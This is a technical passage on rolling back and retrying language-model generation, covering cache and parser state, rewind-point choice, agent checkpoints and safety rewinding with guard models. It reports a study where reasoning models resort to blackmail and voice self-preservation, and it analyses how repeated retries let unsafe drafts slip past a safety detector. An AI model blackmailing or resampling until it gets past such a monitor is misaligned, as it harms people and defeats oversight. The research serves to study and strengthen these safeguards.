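A mask that rarely blocks a likely token does little harm. Melcer and colleagues tested StarCoder2 15B on BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, with a detector for functions that don't exist. The model solved 30.8% of tasks with a mask and 31.6% with either approximately aligned decoding or ASAp. The methods produced different code on only a fifth of the tasks. On those, the model solved 22% with the mask and 26% with either of the other methods.

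Distortion matters more when a developer needs varied outputs, as in fuzzing, which finds bugs by running a program on many altered versions of some starting files. In Parys and colleagues' XML test, the fuzzer ran about 7,985 lines of the program when its starting files came from CARS, compared with 7,115 when they were written under a mask.

The target distribution isn't always what a user wants. A tester who needs to try 00000 would find it in only 70% of batches of 20 strings from the target distribution, but in practically every batch generated with the mask. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found something similar when fuzzing SQLite. The best MCMC variant for fuzzing concentrated its rewriting on places where the model was uncertain, although another variant came closest to the target. It reached 33.7% of the program's branches, compared with 28.3% for a mask. The researchers suggest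 that this variant is better at producing variations on the same file.

If the model gives a wrong but valid answer a higher probability than the right one, even a perfect correction preserves that error. Training the model for the format can work better. Tuccio and colleagues found that, on sign labels and names, their trained model matched or beat the original model with sequential Monte Carlo, even though sequential Monte Carlo used ten times as much generation.

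## Rewinding: what to restore and how far to go back

Deleting the latest tokens from the text is easy, but a rollback also has to restore the software's records that depend on those tokens. If any of these records isn't restored, the model continues from a mixture of two points in the text. The software also has to choose how far to go back, so that it removes the mistake without throwing away good text.

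### What has to go back with the text

| What to restore | What happens if the software forgets it |
|---|---|
| Tokens | The model continues from text that is no longer in the reply |
| Key-value cache | The deleted words still influence every new token |
| Parser or mask state | The mask allows tokens that would have fitted the deleted text |
| Repetition counts | Words lose probability for uses that no longer exist |
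| Detector state | A flag on deleted text counts towards the next alarm |
| Random state | Nobody can reproduce the run exactly |

For each token, the key-value cache holds two vectors in every attention layer of a transformer, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. A token's vectors depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the software can cut the cache at the rewind point and everything before the cut is still correct. The cache doesn't contain the logits for the next token, so the software must either have saved them or run the last remaining token through the model again. If it reruns the token, it must first remove that token's entry, or the token will be in the cache twice.

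If the software rewinds the text without restoring the parser state, the output can be wrong without any error message. Suppose the model in the help-desk example has written `{"summary":"Printer jammed","status":"`, and the software rewinds to just after `jammed` to get a longer summary. If the parser state is unchanged, the mask still allows only `open` and `closed`. The finished output could then be `{"summary":"Printer jammedopen"}`, which is valid JSON but has no status.

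XGrammar, by Dong and colleagues, keeps its current parser stacks and those from previous steps in a single tree, which lets it return to an earlier state without reading the text again. *Weave of Formal Thought* (2026) describes a parser that saves checkpoints in its text buffer so it can try a token and reject it without corrupting its state.

Errors in the repetition counts build up with each retry. Suppose a penalty lowers a token's logit by 0.2 each time the token appears. If the software deletes the same phrase ten times without correcting the counts, the phrase's tokens carry a bias of −2 for the rest of the reply, even where they would be harmless.

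The random state, which determines the random numbers the sampler draws next, needs different treatment. If a rollback restores it and nothing else has changed, the retry uses the same numbers with the same probabilities and writes the failed text again. The software should record the random state at each rewind so that a developer can replay the run later, but let the retry use new numbers. A complete record may still not give an identical replay. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACRFence* that rounding on graphics processors can change the tokens between runs even at a temperature of 0.

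### Models with a recurrent state

Many recent models replace most of their attention layers with recurrent layers, which save memory on long texts. Liou, Nover and colleagues (2026), in *ReplaySSM*, list Nemotron-3, Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.8, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash among these hybrids. A recurrent layer has no entry for each token. It keeps one matrix S of fixed size, and in the design called Mamba-2 each token updates it by the rule

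Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ.

The factor α, between 0 and 1, shrinks what the matrix already holds, and the vectors v and k add the new token's information. Software can't simply cut the latest tokens out of S, because every token has changed the whole matrix. In principle, if it had kept α, v and k, it could undo each step by subtracting the last term and dividing by α. But each division magnifies rounding errors, and with α at 0.5, going back twenty steps would magnify them about a million times.

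The practical solution is to save copies of S, called checkpoints, along the way. *Tandem* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model has to return to token 350 and the latest usable checkpoint is at token 300. The software restores that checkpoint, cuts the attention cache to the same position and processes the next 50 tokens again. If it cut only the attention cache, the recurrent layers would still contain the deleted text.

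Checkpoints take a lot of memory. On Qwen3.5-4B, one copy of the recurrent state takes about 50 MiB, as much as the attention cache for 1,600 tokens. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) gives a figure of about 4,000 tokens or more for its larger model. With a checkpoint every 64 tokens, a 1,000-token reply from Qwen3.5-4B would need 15 copies, or about 750 MiB, and a rewind would reprocess about 32 tokens on average.

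Researchers have studied this trade-off mostly for speculative decoding, where the large model has to undo the small model's drafts when it rejects them. *SpecMamba* (2025) stores every state for the small model but recomputes the large model's states, because it finds that storing them all takes too long. vLLM stores a copy of the state for each drafted token. Liou and colleagues instead keep one checkpoint, plus the inputs (α, v and k) for the new drafts and for up to 16 tokens accepted since the checkpoint. Rejecting a draft then only requires moving a pointer. On two models with about 120 billion parameters, their method produced about 1.8 times as many tokens per second as vLLM's speculative decoding. Rewinding to a point before the checkpoint would still require an older copy.

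Preparing for rollback can take more time than it saves. Chen and colleagues ran a model on a phone to choose the next tap or scroll, and its answers were about 14 tokens long. Configuring llama.cpp to keep rollback states added 614 milliseconds per request, because it forced the whole prompt through a slower calculation. They removed most of that delay by saving states only for the last few tokens.

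### Choosing the rewind point

If each retry regenerates L tokens, from the rewind point to the next check, and passes with probability V, then on average the software needs 1/V retries and regenerates L/V tokens. In the earlier example, the token B lowered the chance of an acceptable ending from .80 to .35. Suppose the check comes 60 tokens after the point where the model chose B. Going back far enough to replace B means regenerating 60/.80, or 75, tokens on average. Keeping B and retrying the other 59 means regenerating 59/.35, or about 169. Going back 500 tokens, with the same .80 chance of passing, means regenerating 500/.80, or 625.

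The best point to return to is therefore usually just before the mistake, but the software can rarely locate it. Banned phrases are an exception, and Antislop goes back to the phrase's first token. Going back a fixed number of tokens doesn't require locating the mistake, and it works when faults are local, such as when a mask leads to a dead end. In code, going back to the reported error line may not be far enough, since a wrong value on line 3 can crash the program on line 12. Going back to the beginning always removes the mistake, but it also discards everything the model got right.

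When nothing reports where the error is, the model's uncertainty can suggest where to rewind to. The usual measure is entropy, which is high when probability is spread over many possible next tokens. In *REWIND*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) find the token with the highest entropy in a solution. They reason that a shaky choice may come before this peak, so they look up to five tokens back for the sharpest rise in entropy. They then move the cut back to a natural break, such as the end of a sentence, if there is one within ten tokens. The model rewrites everything after the cut, and the software compares the probabilities the model gives to the old and new versions to decide whether to keep the new one.

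They added one such rewrite to a method that makes ten rewrites from random points in each block of text. On 500 competition problems, accuracy with Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 72.6% to 77.6%. The extra attempt may explain a little of this gain, but in separate tests, both stepping back from the peak and cutting at a natural break helped. Entropy is still a rough guide, because although wrong answers had more than twice the average entropy of right answers to the same question, peak entropy could be used to distinguish them with an AUROC of only 0.68.

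*GCoT-Decoding* (2026) goes back to the first dip in the model's confidence. With the total number of attempts capped, allowing a second rewind point in each attempt helped slightly, but allowing four or five noticeably lowered accuracy.

### A test on program code

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?*, compared three of these choices on code: the beginning, the reported error line and the least certain statement. Their full method combines the last two:

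1. The model writes code up to the next line break.
2. The software makes the unfinished program runnable, for instance by closing open blocks. It then checks the syntax, runs the example tests that come with the task and looks for repeated lines.
3. If the code passes, the software keeps it and the model continues.
4. If it fails, the software goes back to the position of the reported error.
5. If there is no valid position, or the same position has failed more than twice in a row, it goes back to the least certain statement so far.
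6. It multiplies the weight of the token that began the failed branch by 0.9, and the model tries again.

The process stops when the program is complete or the model has generated 1,536 tokens, including deleted ones. The program is then checked for correctness with hidden tests.

Wu and colleagues compared the rewind points by giving each strategy the same 1,536 tokens per task, using CodeLlama-7B at a temperature of 0.2. HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python functions, and CodeForces2305 contains 90 competition problems.

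| Strategy | HumanEval tasks passed | Tokens per HumanEval task | Rollbacks per HumanEval task | CodeForces problems passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart from the beginning | 23% | 1,224 | – | 2 of 90 |
| Back to the error line | 32% | 935 | 72 | 2 of 90 |
| Full method | 41% | 644 | 13 | 4 of 90 |

The 72 rollbacks suggest that going back to the error line often led to the same failure. The penalty on the failed branch is too slight to prevent this. Each penalty multiplies a weight by 0.9, which is the same as adding a bias of −0.105. At a temperature of 0.2, a token that was nine times as likely as its nearest rival becomes about 59,000 times as likely. If the software applies the penalty after the temperature, even 72 penalties would leave that token 30 times as likely as the rival. Going back to an earlier statement lets the model change something else.

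The researchers also removed parts of the method in turn, again with CodeLlama-7B on HumanEval but at a temperature of 0.

| Version | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 23% |
| Checks without rollback | 25% |
| Rollback guided by uncertainty alone | 27% |
| Rollback guided by reported errors | 33% |
| Full method without the penalty | 37% |
| Full method | 39% |

Most of the gain comes from going back to the reported error. Uncertainty adds six points as a fallback but little on its own. The penalty adds two points, which is only three or four tasks.

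The main experiment covered seven models: CodeLlama-34B and six models with about 7 billion parameters (DeepSeek, StarCoder2, Qwen2.5, Mistral, CodeLlama and SafeCoder). With the full method, the models passed 13 to 20 percentage points more HumanEval tasks than with restarts, and 2 to 4 points more CodeForces problems. But these runs also used temperature 0, at which a restart from the same prompt should produce essentially the same program. CodeLlama-7B accordingly scored 23% both with restarts and with a single ordinary attempt. The experiment therefore shows that rollback beats one attempt, but not that it beats several different attempts. The comparison at 0.2 is fairer, though a higher temperature would have given the restarts more variety.

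Wu and colleagues tested eight measures of uncertainty. Six need only the probabilities the model has already computed:

- the average negative log-probability of the chosen tokens in a statement
- the highest entropy of any token in it
- one minus the top token's probability, taking the least confident position
- the same quantity averaged over the statement
- one minus the gap between the two most likely tokens
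- Gini impurity, which is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities

The other two run the model five times with parts of the network randomly switched off. One takes the entropy of the averaged probabilities, and the other measures how often the runs disagree on the top token.

Highest entropy and average negative log-probability did best overall, but neither was best in every case. On HumanEval with CodeLlama-7B, the eight scores ranged from 36% to 44%, and highest entropy got 39%. Gaps of this size could be due to chance, since each result comes from a single run. The two measures that need five extra runs showed no consistent advantage, so there is little reason to use them. Computing entropy took 2% to 4% of the running time.

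When the software chose a rollback point by entropy and an error line was also available, the two were within three lines of each other in 86% of cases on HumanEval. The functions are so short that three lines can be a large part of the program. Uncertainty was highest at syntax errors, where the parser already reports the position, and much lower at undefined names and wrong values, where a second way to locate the error would be more useful.

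In one run, 58% of the rollbacks on HumanEval came after code ran but gave a wrong result. It is unclear how many of these results were wrong only because the function was unfinished. The models are also old by late-2026 standards, and the evidence on separate components comes from only one of them. A newer model would make fewer simple errors, so rollback might help less.

### Text that the user has already seen

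A rewind can delete text from the prefix, but the reader may have already seen it. Systems that stream their replies therefore use a hold-back buffer, which hides the latest tokens until they pass a check or later tokens push them out of the buffer.

The buffer must hold at least as many tokens as the longest rewind can delete. With a buffer of 100 tokens and a model that writes 50 tokens per second, the first word appears two seconds late, but the text then appears at normal speed. After a rollback, the display pauses until the model has replaced the deleted text.

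For banned phrases the buffer can be much shorter, because the software only needs to hold text that could still become a banned phrase. To block "voice barely above a whisper", it holds nothing until the model writes "voice", and it releases that word as soon as something other than "barely" follows. If a classifier judges whole sentences, the software must hold at least one sentence. Wu and colleagues' method can go back to any earlier line, so the software would have to hide the whole program until it is finished. This delay matters less for code, because people rarely run a program before it is complete.

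If a detector flags text the user has already seen, the software has three poor options. It can rewind only to the first token the user hasn't seen and leave the fault in place, replace the text on the screen, or end the reply. Replacing the text is impossible if another program has acted on it or a voice assistant has spoken it. CARE combines a hold-back buffer with rollback, and the next section gives its results.

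### Actions that a rewind can't undo

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a file editor or a payment service. Rewinding an agent means restoring the state of its tools as well as its conversation. AgentRewind, a system by Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), saves both before each of the model's decisions. A rewind restores files changed or deleted since the save and removes files created since then. With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, agents using AgentRewind completed more long engineering tasks than agents that carried on from the failure or started again with notes from earlier attempts. AgentRewind cannot undo network requests or anything else outside the agent's working folder.

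The most direct danger of rewinding is that the agent repeats an action. Suppose an agent makes a payment, then crashes, and the software restores the conversation from before the payment. The agent has no record of the payment, so it pays again. Banks and other services normally recognise a repeated request by its reference number, but a language model may write a new number the second time. In Zheng and colleagues' tests with simulated services, all ten runs that restored a checkpoint repeated the action, and none of the ten runs without a restore did. They also reviewed 12 agent frameworks and found none that ensures a tool call takes effect only once.

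Rewinding can also let an agent use the same approval twice. If the software returns to the moment after a manager approved an action, the agent has the approval again but no record of using it. In both of Zheng and colleagues' trials, a service that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it twice. A service that kept a list of used approvals rejected the second use. A test result can also become outdated if the software restores an earlier version of the files but leaves "all tests passed" in the conversation.

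Rollback can also allow a check to be repeated until it passes. If a check with a random element catches a faulty program 90% of the time, the program has a 10% chance of passing on a single try but a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten. Generating new text for each try has a similar problem. Suppose 80% of a model's attempts are bad, and a detector misses a tenth of those but never flags a good one. If the software retries until an attempt passes, 29% of the accepted texts are bad.

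In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how common such problems are by restoring a random checkpoint in each of 1,735 runs across five agent frameworks. In 67% of the runs, the checkpoint left out something that mattered to the task, and in 68%, repeating the later steps led to a different result that could affect the outcome. Only 2% of runs involved an action that the checkpoint didn't cover and that the agent had lost track of or could repeat. That figure is low largely because most of the tasks involved local files and simulated settings. An agent that sends messages or buys things would have more opportunities to repeat an action.

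Changing whether the software acts or records first doesn't solve the problem. If it acts first, a crash before it records the action can lead to a second payment. If it records first, a crash before it acts can lead to no payment. In 96 test workflows with a crash between the two steps, acting first failed 90 times and recording first failed 93 times.

A safer design keeps a log of completed actions outside the state that a rewind restores. Zheng and colleagues propose that a second model compare each new request with this log. It would return the recorded result if the request means the same as a logged one, and block the request if it doesn't. They haven't tested this yet, and the second model could get this comparison wrong. A simpler safeguard is to have ordinary software create the reference number and store it in the log, so that a repeated request carries the same number. Where a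 task allows it, the software can also delay an irreversible action until all checks have passed, much as a hold-back buffer delays text.

Agents can help choose their own restore point. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), a model first selects a range of checkpoints that ends before the decision that led to the failing course of action. It then picks one checkpoint from that range, after the software has removed known dead ends and listed how often the agent has already returned to each. There is still little research on recovery. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks and describes rollback as the rarest capability.

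### Rollback, restart or resume

When a tool or model call fails temporarily, an agent can recover without rewinding. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (Panigrahy, Abkin and colleagues, 2026) compared three main ways to recover. A restart begins the task again with the tools reset. Resuming continues from the failure with an error notice in the conversation. Rollback returns the conversation and the tools to the start of the interrupted turn (the work on one user message).

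They interrupted Qwen3 30B either early or late in 30 tasks it normally solves, and measured the energy used per correct result. Like L/V, this measure counts failed runs, because it divides the total energy of all runs by the number of correct results. The table gives the results in kilojoules for runs that kept the key-value cache for earlier text.

| Failure | Restart | Resume | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
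| Model call, early | 1.29 | 1.70 | 1.38 |
| Tool call, early | 1.35 | 1.69 | 1.31 |
| Model call, late | 1.86 | 1.29 | 1.52 |
| Tool call, late | 1.82 | 1.51 | 1.45 |

Early in a task there is little work to lose, and restarting gave a correct result in 112 of 120 runs, compared with 91 for resuming. Late in a task, restarting repeats too much work. Rollback was never the most expensive choice. A developer who used it for every failure would spend 6.5% more on average than one who made the best choice each time, compared with 15% more for always resuming and 19% more for always restarting. Rollback's narrow leads after tool failures are within the variation between tasks. With two other models, resuming was the cheapest tested option after late tool failures.

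Keeping the cache meant the model reprocessed 86% fewer prompt tokens, but it cut the energy used in recovery by only 8%, because writing new text and running tools still took energy. The conversations were at most 7,333 tokens long, and the energy saving should be larger in longer ones.

These failures came from outside, and the agent received an error notice, which it usually doesn't get for its own mistakes. In a smaller experiment, the researchers inserted wrong steps that the tools accepted and excluded runs in which the agent corrected itself. Among the remaining early cases, 3 of 13 resumed runs ended correctly, compared with 12 of 13 restarted ones. The two groups contained different tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but leaving a wrong step in the conversation probably caused many of the failures in the resumed runs.

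## Stopping the same failure from coming back after a rollback

A rollback restores both the prefix and the probabilities that led to the failure. If a continuation from that prefix fails with probability 0.9, five independent retries all fail 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

### Why retries fail again

With greedy decoding, a plain retry is pointless because the model writes the same tokens every time. Sampling can do much the same. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, defaults to a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8. If a token has a probability of 0.73 and only one rival, the temperature raises that probability to just over 0.8, and top-p then removes the rival, so every retry picks the same token.

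An average failure rate also makes retries look more effective than they are. If half of all prefixes always fail and the other half fail 80% of the time, the average is still .9, but all five retries fail 66% of the time, not the 59% that the average implies. In Iyengar (2026), *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Llama 3 8B solved problems from MATH 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one right answer for 96% of them. Based on the measured rates for individual problems, the figure is only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

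Sometimes the cause of a failure lies before the rewind point, so retrying from there can't fix it. *Verifiers in the Loop* (Zhou, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program translated from C into Rust, a language in which a value normally has only one owner at a time. The program passes `message` to a function, which takes ownership of it, and later tries to print `message`. The error appears at the print statement, but the fix is to pass the function a copy. If the software deletes only the print statement, no new version of that statement can work.

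Mistakes in reasoning persist in a similar way. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) kept the first 75% of each answer's tokens and had the model write the rest again. They tested five reasoning models on four sets of mathematics and science problems. When the original answer was wrong, the model reached the same wrong answer again between 14% and 62% of the time, depending on the model and the problems. Many of the other retries may have reached a different wrong answer.

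A deleted idea can also return later in the text. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues studied this in *Thought Branches* (2025), using a test scenario where reasoning models sometimes resort to blackmail. They removed a sentence from a model's reasoning, let the model continue, and removed any later sentence with a similar meaning. Statements about self-preservation stopped returning after about one to four removals. Sentences that planned the blackmail were harder to get rid of, and removing them changed the outcome more.

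### CARE: rewind, then change how the model continues

*CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on what to change after a rollback. It begins with a pilot study that applied contrastive decoding to every token of every reply. At each step, the software subtracted α times the logits of an uncensored version of the same model that was also instructed to obey every command. As α rose from 0 to 1, the share of harmful replies fell from 12.28% to 6.55%, but the quality score for replies that had been harmless to begin with fell from 64.5 to almost nothing.

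The collapse may come from CARE's formula, which leaves out the original contrastive decoding step of first discarding implausible tokens. With α at 1, any token that both models rate the same gets a score of zero, whether it is an ordinary word or nonsense.

CARE changes the generation only after an alarm. In the main experiment, it worked as follows:

1. The model writes a reply, and the software holds back the latest 40 tokens from the user.
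2. After every 20 new tokens, a guard model (a classifier for harmful replies) judges the request together with the whole reply so far.
3. If the guard flags the reply, the software deletes the 40 hidden tokens and restores the key-value cache to match.
4. The model fills the buffer again, usually with some change to how it generates.
5. The guard checks the new text, and the software allows up to five such attempts.

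The researchers compared several ways to do the fourth step. Plain resampling samples again without changing anything. Contrastive decoding applies the subtraction from the pilot, but only while the model refills the buffer. ARGS uses the guard as its reward model to score the ten most likely tokens at each step.

The paper's own method, Introspection, shows the model the request and the rejected reply, and asks for a brief self-criticism that begins "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". The software puts this text at the start of the buffer, cutting it off if it is longer than the buffer, and the model continues from there.

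The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on BeaverTails, a set of prompts for testing safety. GPT-4o scored the quality of each reply out of 100 by comparing it with a reply of its own. The contrastive and ARGS rows use the strongest settings tested.

| Regeneration after a rollback | Harmful replies | Quality | Average wait in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain resampling | 10.06% | 58.3 | 66 |
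| ARGS | 6.59% | 56.2 | 61 |
| Fixed opening phrase only | 6.09% | 55.2 | 54 |
| Self-criticism without a set opening | 5.79% | 54.7 | 58 |
| Contrastive decoding | 4.57% | 49.6 | 58 |
| Introspection | 4.53% | 56.0 | 57 |

Plain resampling removed less than a fifth of the harmful replies. A version that resampled once and then stopped checking reached 10.72%, so further checks and retries gained only 0.7 points. Contrastive decoding and Introspection were equally safe, but Introspection preserved more quality. The exact wording mattered little, since opening with "...wait" gave 4.44%.

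The model can return to the same content even when the context has changed. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to find out where a girl lives. The guard stops the reply three times. After each apology, the model begins a new list of suggestions, and the advice to ask mutual friends keeps reappearing.

Applying one strong change for longer can reduce harmful replies more than checking repeatedly. In another version, the software rewound once and then used contrastive decoding for the rest of the reply, with no further checks. Harmful replies fell to 3.54%, but quality also fell, to 45.4.

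### More retries or a longer buffer

Hu and colleagues tested two ways of spending more effort on Introspection. One allowed up to 28 retries with a fixed buffer. The other allowed a single retry but lengthened the buffer from 20 tokens to 60. The share of harmful replies levelled off near 4.5% with more retries, but fell to about 1% with longer buffers and was still falling. Quality declined gradually in both cases.

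The benefit of more retries levels off because the first few fix the easy cases. The remaining replies have prefixes that almost inevitably lead to more harmful text, such as the introduction to a list of methods. A longer buffer lets the software delete that introduction. It also leaves more room for the self-criticism and a new start, since the apology alone could fill most of a 20-token buffer.

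Each retry makes the user wait longer. Hu and colleagues calculate the wait in tokens as b × (1 + r), where b is the buffer length and r is the number of retries. With a 40-token buffer and a speed of 50 tokens per second, the user waits 40 tokens (0.8 seconds) for a reply that raises no alarm and 240 tokens (4.8 seconds) for one that uses five retries. Introspection's average wait of 57 tokens therefore includes long delays on a small share of replies.

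The result of about 1% came with an average wait of 120 tokens. By the formula, a 60-token buffer gives a 120-token wait only if replies average one retry each, more than twice the rate in the main experiment. The paper also gives two different buffer lengths for the retry test, 40 tokens in the text and 20 in the figure caption. Longer buffers plausibly help, but how much is uncertain.

All these results come from one 7-billion-parameter model tested on one set of prompts. The guard that triggered the rollbacks also scored the final replies, so harmful text it failed to detect counted as safe.

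A second experiment, described in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, partly addresses these problems. It tested CARE on Qwen3-4B with the streaming classifier as guard, again with 40 tokens and five retries. Two other models judged the results. By the stricter model's ratings, the share of safe replies rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, with an average wait of 70 tokens. When Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, the share rose from 43.8% to 72.0%, with an average wait of 101 tokens. The two papers share several authors, so this isn't an independent replication.

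### How retries select what the detector misses

Retrying until a draft passes also gives the detector more chances to miss an unsafe one. Suppose 90% of the drafts for some prompt are unsafe, and the detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the safe drafts. Then 9% of all drafts are unsafe and undetected (.9 × .1), 9.9% are safe and accepted (.1 × .99), and the remaining 81.1% trigger an alarm.

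Let u be the chance that a draft is unsafe and passes, and s the chance that it passes at all. With up to N independent attempts, the chance of releasing an unsafe text is

(u/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

Iyengar derives this formula for correct answers, and it works the same way for unsafe ones. Here u is .09 and s is .189.

| Attempts allowed | Unsafe text released | Safe text released | Nothing released |
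|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (stop at the first alarm) | 9% | 10% | 81% |
| 3 | 22% | 24% | 53% |
| 6 | 34% | 37% | 28% |
| Unlimited | 48% | 52% | 0% |

In every row, 48% of the released texts are unsafe. Retrying doesn't make the accepted texts worse, but it releases more of them. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes the same argument about programs that a model rewrites until they pass a test. More attempts can't reduce the chance that the test accepts a wrong program, so accuracy has a ceiling no matter how many attempts are allowed. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

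Retrying works much better when it makes unsafe drafts less likely. Suppose the software changes the context after the first alarm, and only half of the new drafts are unsafe. With unlimited retries and the same detector, it releases unsafe text 16% of the time instead of 48%, and safe text the other 84%. Stopping at the first alarm still releases unsafe text less often than either kind of retry.

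The translation experiments show a similar effect with a compiler as the detector. On 300 C programs, 82.0% of the translations from Zhou and colleagues' full system compiled, compared with 72.3% for a simpler method that rewrites the whole program in response to error messages. The share that behaved exactly like the original was 8.3% for the full system and 9.3% for the simpler method. That difference is within the margin of error, so the extra programs that compiled brought no measurable gain in correct behaviour.

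Adding detectors helps less than it seems to, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight judge models. A majority vote among judges helps only if it raises the acceptance rate of right answers by a larger factor than that of wrong ones. The judges met this condition on GPQA but not on the mathematics problems.

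### Changing the token or the temperature

The smallest remedy is to penalise or mask the token that began the failed text, at that position only. This adds almost no computation and doesn't restrict tokens elsewhere in the reply, and a mask works even with greedy decoding. Wu and colleagues chose a penalty over a mask so that the token stays available if the software later returns to the same point. But a mild penalty has little effect when the model gives the token a very high probability, so it makes sense to increase the penalty after each failure.

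Masking the token that began a failure works best against a particular wording, such as a banned phrase, and much less well against an error in meaning. The software also has to know which token that was. In CARE, the first token in the buffer is just the one 40 tokens back, so masking it could block a word that didn't cause the failure.

Raising the temperature doesn't require knowing where the fault began. In CARE, the best temperature for writing the self-criticism was 1.1, and much higher values did worse. But temperature has little effect where the model is nearly certain. If one token has a probability of .99 and there is only one alternative, a temperature of 1.5 lowers that probability only to about .96. The chance that five retries include the alternative rises from 5% to 20%, provided no filter removes it first.

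The higher temperature also affects every other token in the retry, including those that were right, so the software should return to the normal temperature once the text passes its check.

### Going back further or changing the context

When different wordings fail in the same way, the cause is probably earlier in the text. Zhou and colleagues' system runs the compiler whenever the model completes a statement, block or function. After a failure, it deletes the last statement and adds the compiler's message to the context. If the same error keeps returning, it goes back further and deletes the enclosing block, or the whole function if no block is open.

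They tested the parts of this method with Qwen3-4B on 100 C programs. Every version could also restart the whole translation, within the same token budget.

| Version | Programs that compiled | Tokens per program |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 85% | 3,580 |
| Never deletes more than a statement | 79% | 3,623 |
| No compiler messages during a retry | 74% | 4,138 |
| Restarts at the first failure | 70% | 4,417 |

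Going back further gained six programs, which could be partly chance. The share that compiled before any restart was 44% either way. The system sometimes went back too far and threw away correct code. A similar rule helped Wu and colleagues cut rollbacks per task from 72 to 13.

Even a longer rewind often fails to reach the cause. Among C programs whose first ordinary translation didn't compile, the method fixed 50% of the 12 that needed changes only on the lines the compiler reported, and 30% of the 27 that needed changes only elsewhere, though both groups are small. In a streamed reply, the hold-back buffer also limits how far the software can rewind.

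Adding information to the context changes the probability of every later token, so a system can redirect the model without identifying a token to block. Removing compiler messages lowered the share of programs that compiled before any restart from 44% to 21%. These messages are unusually useful because they show what is wrong and where, whereas a safety classifier may report only that a reply is unsafe.

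Text that the model writes itself at that point seems to work better than a fixed message. In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing, for example, doubt or ethical concern. Handwritten sentences barely changed how often the models went on to blackmail or whistleblow, while sentences with the same meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects. The CARE results agree. Replies were harmful 6.09% of the time after the fixed opening phrase alone, compared with 4.53% when the model wrote its own self-criticism.

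Text added to the context can also influence the rest of the reply. In CARE, the user sees the apology, which refers to text that is no longer there. After a false alarm, the model apologises for something harmless.

### When to stop

Each alarm is evidence that the prompt is hard. Suppose nine prompts in ten are easy, with 5% of drafts unsafe, and the tenth is hard, with 90% unsafe. With the same detector as before, a draft triggers an alarm about 5% of the time on an easy prompt and 81% of the time on a hard one. After one alarm, the chance that the prompt is hard rises from 10% to 62%. After a second alarm on a fresh draft, it rises to 96%. Two alarms are a strong reason to change the method or stop, even if the budget allows more attempts.

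Whether another attempt is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake does. On the hard prompt, each attempt releases a safe text 9.9% of the time and an unsafe one 9% of the time. Ignoring the extra computation, another attempt is worthwhile only if a safe reply does at least 0.9 times as much good as an unsafe one does harm. That may be true when the failure is a cliché, but not when it is instructions for a weapon.

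A retry budget should also count regenerated tokens, because ten short rewinds can cost less than one long one.

What the software does when the retry budget runs out matters as much as the size of the budget. After its last failed attempt, CARE lets generation continue, so harmful text can reach the user. Hu and colleagues suggest refusing at that point, but leave this for future work. Refusal is the better choice for safety failures, but for matters of style the software can accept the flawed text, as Antislop does when the model picks a banned phrase again despite its penalty. Zhou and colleagues' system returns the unfinished program with its error messages for use in the next full attempt.

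Anthropic's hosted models can stop a reply partway through and return a stop reason of "refusal". Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* tells developers to remove or rephrase the message that triggered the refusal, or to clear the conversation. Continuing without doing so "will result in continued refusals", so here too the cause stays in the prefix until someone removes it.

### What to log

A developer can recognise a loop only if the software keeps a record of the text it deletes. For each rewind, the software should log the rewind point, the deleted text, the type of alarm and its score, the remedy in use and the number of tokens regenerated so far. It should also log whether the reply ended in a pass, a refusal or an exhausted budget. For hosted models, the equivalent record is the stop reason and its details. Anthropic's details include a category, such as "cyber", and a short explanation.

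| Pattern in the log | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Same rewind point, same deleted text | Greedy decoding, reused random numbers or a weak penalty | Mask the token or sample with new random numbers |
| Same rewind point, different text, same alarm | A cause before the rewind point | Go back further |
| Same alarm at later and later points | The model keeps returning to the same idea | Change the context or stop |
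| Two rewind points that alternate | Each correction triggers the other failure | Go back to before both points |
| A pass after many alarms, with a score close to the threshold | A possible miss by the detector | Use a different check before release |

A simple counter can miss some repeated failures. Wu and colleagues store the last error location and the number of failures in a row at that location. If errors alternate between lines 8 and 12, the count returns to one each time, and the software never tries a different rewind point. Keeping a separate count for each location would catch this. Not resetting the counts after every passed check would also help, since a model can write one good line and then fail in the same place again.

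## Training a model to rewind itself

In CARE, the generating model criticises its own text only after a separate guard model detects a problem. Developers can also train the generating model to detect problems itself. They add a special token to its vocabulary that works as a command to delete recent text, and train the model to produce it after a mistake. The model computes a logit for this token at every step, as it does for any other token, so it checks the text continuously without a second model.

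### A backspace token

*SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) addresses errors that build up as a text grows. If each token has a 1% chance of taking the text outside anything resembling the training data, only 37% of 100-token texts avoid this. Once it happens, the model has no examples of how to continue. The method adds a backspace token, which deletes the token before it, so the model can undo the error.

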